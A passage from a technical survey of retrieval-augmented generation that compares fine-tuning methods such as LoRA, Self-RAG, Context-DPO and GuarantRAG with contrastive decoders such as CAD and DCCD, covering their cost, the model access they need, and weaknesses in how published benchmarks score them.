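Suppose two relevant tokens have additions of 2 and 3 and an irrelevant one has −1. At ξ = 5, these become 4.82, 4.98 and −3.81. The gap between the relevant tokens shrinks from 1 to 0.16, while the gap between the irrelevant token and the nearer relevant one grows from 3 to 8.6. Because softmax turns gaps into probability ratios, the addition favours that relevant token over the irrelevant one by a factor of about 5,600 instead of 20.

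Liu and colleagues trained on up to 7,000 questions from each of five datasets. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and learns two small matrices whose product is the weight update. One test gave the model the correct passages and three distractors, and the other gave it the top five search results. The scores are averages over the five datasets, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the expected answer.

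| Model | Distractors, untrained | Distractors, LoRA | Distractors, LoRA with $g$ | Search, untrained | Search, LoRA | Search, LoRA with $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3 | 72.4 | 74.7 | 24.7 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 23.2 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.4 | 72.3 | 74.7 | 31.5 | 44.1 | 45.7 |

The new function helps every model, and it also adds about 2 points with full fine-tuning. But ordinary LoRA gains 11 to 20 points and the function adds only 1 to 3 more, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that standard fine-tuning is badly suited to the task. With ordinary LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B already answered 95.3% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly despite the distractors.

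The same study also raised scores without training by putting the question before the documents instead of after them. GPT-4o's score on NQ rose from 56.3 to 61.2, and untrained Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 46.7 to 52.4. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model can use the question while processing the documents only if the question comes first.

### Learning to judge the passages

A model can also learn to rate retrieved passages as part of its output. *Self-RAG* (2023) adds special tokens to the vocabulary for this. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), these tokens indicate whether to retrieve anything, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports what the model has just written, and whether the whole response is useful. The support token's value is full, partial or none.

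A separate critic model inserts these tokens into the examples before training. The main model then learns to predict them like any other token, so it needs no critic when answering questions. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) reports that the training set has more than 150,000 examples. To answer a question, the model processes up to ten passages in parallel, writes a candidate segment from each, and uses its own verdicts to decide which candidates to continue.

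Self-RAG is therefore a decoding method as well as a training method. Like the relevance check in Chain-of-Note, its judgments are better at catching irrelevant passages than false ones, because an answer based on a false passage is still fully supported by that passage.

Reinforcement learning can teach a similar skill without a target text for every example, because it scores the model's own output. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses it to train a model, EviOmni, to extract useful evidence from retrieved passages. In one test, the researchers gave a 1.5-billion-parameter version five relevant passages and up to eight irrelevant ones. Its performance fell only slightly, and even with all eight it did better than FILCO, an earlier filtering method, did with none. The irrelevant passages were random, so this was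 a fairly mild test.

### Preference training for faithfulness

*Context-DPO* (2024) trains a model to follow the supplied text. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt $x$. The preferred reply $y_w$ is faithful to the text, and the rejected reply $y_l$ is not. The loss compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{ref}$:

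$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

As before, σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The number β controls how far the model may move from the original.

For the Lyon passage, the preferred reply is Lyon and the rejected one is Paris. The loss starts at 0.69, when both models are identical. With β = 1, it falls to 0.23 once training has raised the probability of Lyon from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowered that of Paris from 0.3 to 0.1. Swapping the two labels would train the model to resist the passage, using the same formula.

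This kind of training is closely related to CAD. DPO is a shortcut for maximizing a reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. If the reward for a token were $\log(p_{ctx}/p_{mem})$, the best possible prediction would be

$$\pi(y) \propto p_{ctx}(y)\left(\frac{p_{ctx}(y)}{p_{mem}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which is CAD with α = 1/β. Context-DPO learns its reward from pairs of replies instead, so the two methods won't give the same answers. Like CAD, it has no term for whether the text is true, but it builds its preference for the text into the weights.

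### GuarantRAG: a trained reader and an untrained writer

GuarantRAG, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combines preference training with a change to decoding. It produces an answer in four steps:

1. A small trained model decides whether the question needs retrieval.
2. The untrained base model drafts an answer from memory.
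3. A copy of the base model, trained with DPO, drafts a second answer from the documents.
4. The base model writes the final answer, while the decoder steers it towards the second draft.

In the DPO training, the preferred reply is the content of the documents and the rejected reply is the model's answer from memory, even when that answer is right. Zhao and colleagues justify this by saying that the trained copy never writes the final answer.

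For the last step, another model splits the second draft into segments with one fact each. At every token, the decoder finds the segment $s^*$ most similar to the sentence in progress and adds its vector to the base model's own vector $h_t$:

$$z = W\left(h_t + \gamma\,h(s^*)\right) = W h_t + \gamma\,W h(s^*)$$

The second form shows that each token in the vocabulary gets a fixed bonus or penalty for as long as the same segment stays selected. The decoder therefore favours the segment's words, but the base model still determines their order.

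In one example, a document says the 2023 earthquakes reduced Turkey's growth rate from a projected 5.2% to 2.8%. A competing method gave the 2.8% but described the projection only as "projected levels", while GuarantRAG stated both figures. Across five question sets, GuarantRAG averaged 75.8 with Qwen3 14B, compared with 62.8 for ordinary retrieval and 67.2 for Self-RAG. The exact size of the lead is uncertain because the paper reports two averages for GuarantRAG with Qwen3 14B in thinking mode, 76.7 in one table and 74.2 in another, for what appears to be the same test.

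GuarantRAG kept 90.3% of its performance when half of the documents were irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues did not add false documents. The design offers little protection against them, because the trained copy learns to rely on the documents over memory and the decoder then steers the final answer towards that copy's output.

### Do training and decoding add up?

Few studies run training and decoding methods on the same model and data. GuarantRAG's ablation does, testing each part alone and both together with Qwen3 14B on HotpotQA, and it reports exact match.

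| | Ordinary decoding | Joint decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Without DPO training | 34.5 | 37.1 |
| With DPO training | 38.2 | 40.7 |

Training adds 3.7 points, the decoder adds 2.6, and together they add 6.2, almost exactly the sum. This result comes from one model on one dataset, and both training and the decoder make the model rely more on the retrieved documents.

A contrastive decoder could undo the effect of training a model to resist false passages. Suppose this training raises the probability of Paris, given the false passage, from 0.3 to 0.6, while the closed-book probability stays at 0.8. Ordinary decoding now answers Paris. CAD with α = 1 gives Paris a weight of 0.36/0.8 = 0.45 and Lyon a weight of 0.16/0.2 = 0.80, so the answer goes back to Lyon. ACD would keep Paris, because it mixes the two predictions and both give Paris the higher probability.

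Nobody seems to have tested directly whether contrastive decoding helps a model already trained to withstand bad retrieval. The experiments on RetRobust, RAAT and Liu and colleagues' method include no contrastive decoder. The closest older evidence is CAD's mixed effect on FLAN-T5, which had been trained on NQ. *ParetoRAG* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a RetRobust model also benefits from better sentence selection, but that changes the search step, not decoding. Mo and colleagues' OpenDecoder combines fine-tuning with altered attention, but only against irrelevant text.

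A model trained with RetRobust, RAAT or Context-DPO needs less computation per answer than one using CAD or ACD, because it runs once per token instead of twice. Methods that also change decoding lose some of this advantage. In one test, an answer took 3.2 seconds with ordinary retrieval, 4.2 with GuarantRAG and 5.4 with Self-RAG.

Training requires data, access to the model's weights, and a new run for each new base model. RetRobust needs only a thousand questions, but *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) points out that covering more kinds of noise takes more resources. RAAT, for example, computes four losses for every question.

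These studies test little besides question answering, so harm to other abilities is mostly unmeasured. One hint comes from Yoran and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on two multi-step datasets and tested it on a third, Bamboogle. With random passages, the fine-tuned model, RetRobust, scored 43.6, compared with 39.5 for the best prompted version without a filter. With top results, RetRobust scored 64.7, but the best prompted version scored 68.9. The robustness carried over to new questions, apparently with some loss of skill, though Bamboogle has only about 120 questions and the prompted model was given more worked examples.

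Training also fixes one policy for every user, so the same model cannot suit both the tenant asking about her lease and the patient asking about a dose. An operator could keep separate LoRA weights for each purpose, but the system would then have to identify which purpose applies, as it must with IGD.

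## Cost, access and why published results disagree

Published figures for how much work a modified decoder does per answer differ even for a single method. For CAD, they range from 1.18 to 2 times the work of ordinary decoding, depending on what the researchers count.

### Passes, tokens and seconds

In this table, ordinary decoding costs 1.

| Method | What the researchers counted | Cost | Source |
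|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Forward passes per token | 2 | Kim and colleagues |
| CAD | Tokens processed | 1.18 | Lee and colleagues |
| CAD | Time, one question at a time | 1.32 | Lee and colleagues |
| CAD | Time for a whole test set | 1.6 to 1.8 | Li and colleagues |
| ACD | Forward passes per token | 2 | Kim and colleagues |
| MICD | Forward passes per token | 3 | Kim and colleagues |
| AoR | Tokens processed | 1.71 | Lee and colleagues |
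| AoR | Time, one question at a time | 1.30 | Lee and colleagues |
| LeEns | Time per token | 1.11 to 1.16 | Qiu and colleagues |
| CLeHe | Time per token | 1.16 to 1.18 | Qiu and colleagues |
| DCCD, $n$ documents | Forward passes per token | $n+1$ | Li and colleagues |
| DCCD, 5 or 10 documents | Time for a whole test set | 3.7 to 4.8 | Li and colleagues |

CAD needs two forward passes (runs of the model) for each token it predicts, one with the passage in the prompt and one without it. The second prompt is shorter, so CAD adds little processing when the answer is short. Suppose the prompt has 250 tokens with the passage and 40 without it. For a 5-token answer, ordinary decoding processes 255 tokens and CAD processes 300, or 1.18 times as many. For a 1,000-token answer, the ratio is 1.83.

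AoR processed more tokens than CAD but took slightly less time. Lee and colleagues timed both methods only on ordinary passages, where AoR accepts 82% to 86% of first answers and stops, but their token count also includes counterfactual passages, which need many more repairs. Waiting times also vary around AoR's average. If accepted answers take no extra time, rejected ones must take nearly three times as long as an ordinary answer.

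LeEns runs the model on up to 20 documents at once, yet adds at most 16% to the time per token. This is probably because the GPU loads the model's weights once per step for all 20 runs, and with a single user this loading takes most of the time. On a busy server, the extra runs would take capacity from other users' requests, so the overhead would be higher.

With five documents, DCCD makes six passes per token. It processes about three times as many prompt tokens as ordinary decoding, because each document appears once in the joined prompt, once alone and once in the yes-or-no check. It takes about four times as long. On NQ with ten documents, Qwen3.5 2B took 1.8 seconds per question with DCCD and 0.4 with ordinary decoding.

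Extra computation alone does not explain the gains. When Lee and colleagues took a majority vote among three ordinary samples, which tripled the computation, the average score rose from 67.5 to 67.7, compared with 74.9 for AoR.

### What the provider has to expose

| Access needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| Text only | Prompting, RobustRAG's keyword version, AoR with strict-prompt repairs |
| Probability of the model's own answer | The internal-confidence rule |
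| Scores for the whole vocabulary at every token | CAD, ACD, AdaCAD, ARR, No-Worse CAD, IGD, LeEns, DCCD |
| Layers or attention | CLeHe, DoLa, LFD, DeCoRe, OpenDecoder |
| Weights, for training | RetRobust, RAAT, Context-DPO, OpenDecoder |

On NQ-Swap, AoR gained 8.3 points with contrastive repairs but only 4.2 when it worked from text alone, using repairs from a strict prompt. The text-only version used fewer tokens than the contrastive one, though still 1.56 times as many as ordinary decoding.

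OpenAI's interface has offered log-probabilities for a short list of top tokens with some of its models, so Jiang and colleagues are too sweeping when they say that GPT-4 returns only text and therefore cannot run ARR. They say the same of Claude. Access to log-probabilities differs between models from the same provider, so an operator has to check the exact version.

A short list of token probabilities is enough for some decoders but not for others. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 with the passage and is missing from the closed-book list, whose last entry has 0.001. Its closed-book probability is between 0 and 0.001. An even geometric mixture of the two predictions gives it a weight of at most $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.001}$, or 0.014, which will rarely matter. CAD with α = 1 gives it a weight of at least $0.2^2/0.001 = 40$, with no upper limit, so the decoder cannot rank two missing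 tokens. Filling in 0.001 for every missing token would solve this and might prevent some of the absurd outputs that tiny denominators cause, but the result would differ from the CAD used in published tests.

Controlling a hosted model's token choices from outside also takes one request per prompt for each token generated, so a 30-token answer from ten documents in separate prompts would take 300 requests.

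### Five results for CAD

Published results differ even more on accuracy than on cost. All rows below use NQ except the last, which averages results on NQ, SQuAD and HotpotQA over six models.

| Source | Model | Passages | α | Measure | Ordinary | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, base | Known to be right | 1 | Exact match | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, base | Top search result | 0.5 | Exact match | 33.3 | 29.2 |
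| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Top five results | 0.25 | Exact match | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B, instruction-tuned | Top five results | 0.2 | Answer appears in the reply | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | Six instruction-tuned models | Right, some with distractors | 1 | F1 | 74.7 | 72.6 |

The one gain, 0.2 points, amounts to eight questions out of 3,610, so the fair reading is that CAD made no difference there.

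Differences in contrast strength explain much of the spread in published results. Lee and colleagues varied contrast strength while holding everything else fixed, and measured the change from ordinary sampling.

| α | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | +5.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| 2 | +8.0 | −7.7 |

The headline loss of 2.1 points depends on a choice between two settings that performed almost equally on the development questions, where α = 0.5 gained 2.67 points on average and α = 1 gained 2.66. The study used α = 1 because its rule was to keep the setting recommended by the original work whenever it came within 0.1 points of the best. With α = 0.5, CAD would have shown almost no loss on ordinary passages while keeping three quarters of its gain on counterfactual ones.

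But differences in strength can't fully explain the conflicting results. At α = 0.25, Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's score on the agreement questions of TriState-Bench fell from 64.8 to 41.5. Qiu and colleagues used the same strength on a model also called Llama 3 8B, and its score on NQ fell by half a point.

The scores for ordinary decoding offer a better clue. Jiang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B passages known to be right and got 31.6. Kim and colleagues gave it the top search result, which was the right passage for only 39% of questions, and got 33.3. On the questions where that result was right, ordinary decoding scored 63.1, about twice what Jiang and colleagues got. This 31-point gap probably comes from the form of the answers rather than from differences between the two sets of NQ questions. Kim and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, which show a base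 model what a short answer looks like and where it ends. Without such examples, a base model often keeps writing, and CAD can make that worse.

Badly formed answers can also make CAD look good. With Llama 2 7B and five documents, Qiu and colleagues found that CAD raised the score on NQ from 19.6 to 38.9. Kim and colleagues tested the same model on NQ with one document and found that CAD lowered the score from 31.4 to 25.6. The 19.6 that Qiu and colleagues got from ordinary decoding with five documents is lower than the 25.5 that Kim and colleagues got with no documents. Those five-document answers probably had a problem other than a conflict with memory, and CAD happened to fix it.

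Instruction tuning reduces the losses from CAD but does not eliminate them. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, CAD lowered Llama 3 8B's NQ score by 16.9 points in the base version and 9.9 in the instruction-tuned version. For Mistral 7B, the losses were 23.4 and 9.3 points.

Passage quality matters less than one might expect. When Kim and colleagues split the NQ results for Llama 3 8B by passage quality, CAD lost 4.7 points on right passages and 3.8 on noisy ones. They also calculated how ACD would score with perfect noise detection, using the passage fully when it was right and ignoring it otherwise. That raised Llama 3 8B from 35.5 to 37.0 on NQ and slightly lowered its score on TriviaQA. With ordinary search results, a decoder of this kind therefore has little to gain from better noise detection, at least on these questions.

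### The same replies under four scorers

F1 penalizes overlong answers nearly as heavily as exact match does. The long answer about Sudan scores zero on exact match, and a 20-word sentence containing that one-word answer gets an F1 of about 0.10. Jiang and colleagues' F1 scores on NQ fell from 47.7 to 30.7, so we can't tell from them how many of CAD's answers were wrong and how many were only too long.

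Checking whether the reply contains the answer is, by contrast, too lenient. Li and colleagues point out that a model can score well by copying out the passage or listing several candidates, so they keep only the first sentence of each reply.

Lee and colleagues scored the same replies in four ways. These are CAD's changes relative to ordinary sampling, with figures marked "about" calculated from their averages.

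| Scorer | NQ-Swap | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +5.5 | −2.1 |
| Reply contains the answer | about +7 | −1.1 |
| Judge model, Qwen2.5 32B | +0.9 | −3.8 |
| Judge model, Gemma 4 31B | about +5 | −2.7 |

CAD scores lower on ordinary passages with all four scorers, so the loss is real and not just an effect of length. On NQ-Swap, CAD gains with all four, but the size of the gain varies. Averaged over both columns, CAD shows a gain with Gemma as the scorer and a loss with Qwen.

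As a judge, Qwen rejected 35% of the NQ-Swap answers that were identical to the reference answer, while Gemma rejected 0.5%. The reference answers in NQ-Swap are false by design, and Qwen probably rejected matching answers because it had memorized the true ones, even though it was instructed to judge only against the references. A judge model can have the same conflict between memorized facts and the text it is given as the model it evaluates.

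Scoring by exact match instead of F1 can even reverse a result. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B answers in full sentences, so its exact-match scores are close to zero. On TriState-Bench, CAD raised its exact match from 1.3 to 2.8 but lowered its F1 from 21.0 to 17.8. Jiang and colleagues rely on F1 for this model.

### Weak points in the tests themselves

**Swapped names.** In other benchmarks, as in RAAT's test, the text around a swapped name or date can reveal that the answer is false. An altered passage in NQ-Swap dates Irish independence to 1971, "after the Irish War of Independence", which ended in 1921. A false passage in TriState-Bench calls John Adams the first president of the United States but gives him Washington's years in office, 1789 to 1797. Li and colleagues note that a model can also settle a conflict over a public fact from memory, without weighing the documents. DRQA prevents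 this by using invented facts, but it therefore cannot test whether a decoder makes good use of memory.

**Different openings.** Many of the sample replies that Li and colleagues print for Qwen3.5 2B begin with "Based on the provided search results", the kind of stock opening that worried Kim and colleagues. If the documents raise the probability of "Based" as the first token from 0.01 to 0.90, and one other token takes the rest, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.72, compared with 0.48 for the persuasive passage about Lyon. AdaCAD would therefore apply a stronger contrast to a stock phrase than to a false capital city. From then on, the closed-book run has to continue a sentence about search results that it never received.

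Differences between the prompts can make this worse. In the DCCD experiments, the prompt with documents tells the model to answer concisely using only the search results, while the prompt without them contains just the question, so the contrast between the two reflects the change in instructions as well as the documents. Lee and colleagues avoid most of this problem by asking for "only the answer, a few words at most" in both prompts.

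**Short answers.** Jiang and colleagues limited answers to 32 tokens, Lee and colleagues limited their short answers to 48, and Li and colleagues used a limit of 60. These tests cannot show how contrastive decoding performs over several paragraphs, where an early mistake stays in the text that every later prediction builds on. A passage may also be relevant to only one part of a long answer, a case that Kim and colleagues leave to future work.

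The main comparisons in all five papers stop at 14 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues also tested larger models, where CAD raised the average of counterfactual and ordinary scores from 72.3 to 74.4 with Qwen3 32B and left it at 68.9 with Llama 3.1 70B. Results differed more between model families. The same CAD setting raised the average by 4.0 points with Qwen3 8B and lowered it by 8.5 with OLMo-2 13B, so an average over six models depends heavily on which six the researchers choose.

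Researchers usually reimplement the methods they compare against, so two papers can test different decoders under the same name. Li and colleagues implemented CoCoA from its published formula. Jiang and colleagues seem to have run the public code, at least with Llama 2 13B, where CoCoA's scores on TriState-Bench are identical to those of CAD with α = 0.5. With Mistral 7B, however, their CoCoA scored 55.5 on correction and CAD with α = 0.5 scored 87.0, so it is unclear which decoder the name refers to even within one paper.

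### What a fair test must report

- Scores without a passage and with ordinary decoding, using the same prompt and worked examples as the new method.
- Separate results for correction, resistance, agreement and irrelevant passages, with some false passages that people or models wrote from scratch.
- Results at several contrast strengths, and how the researchers chose the setting for each method, including the rivals.
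- The full prompts for both predictions, the exact model versions, and the formula or code behind every rival.
- At least two kinds of scoring, the average length of the replies, and a check that any judge model accepts the reference answers themselves.
- Tokens processed and time taken, with the number of simultaneous requests, and a simple baseline that gets the same amount of computation.
- The number of questions and a confidence interval for each difference.
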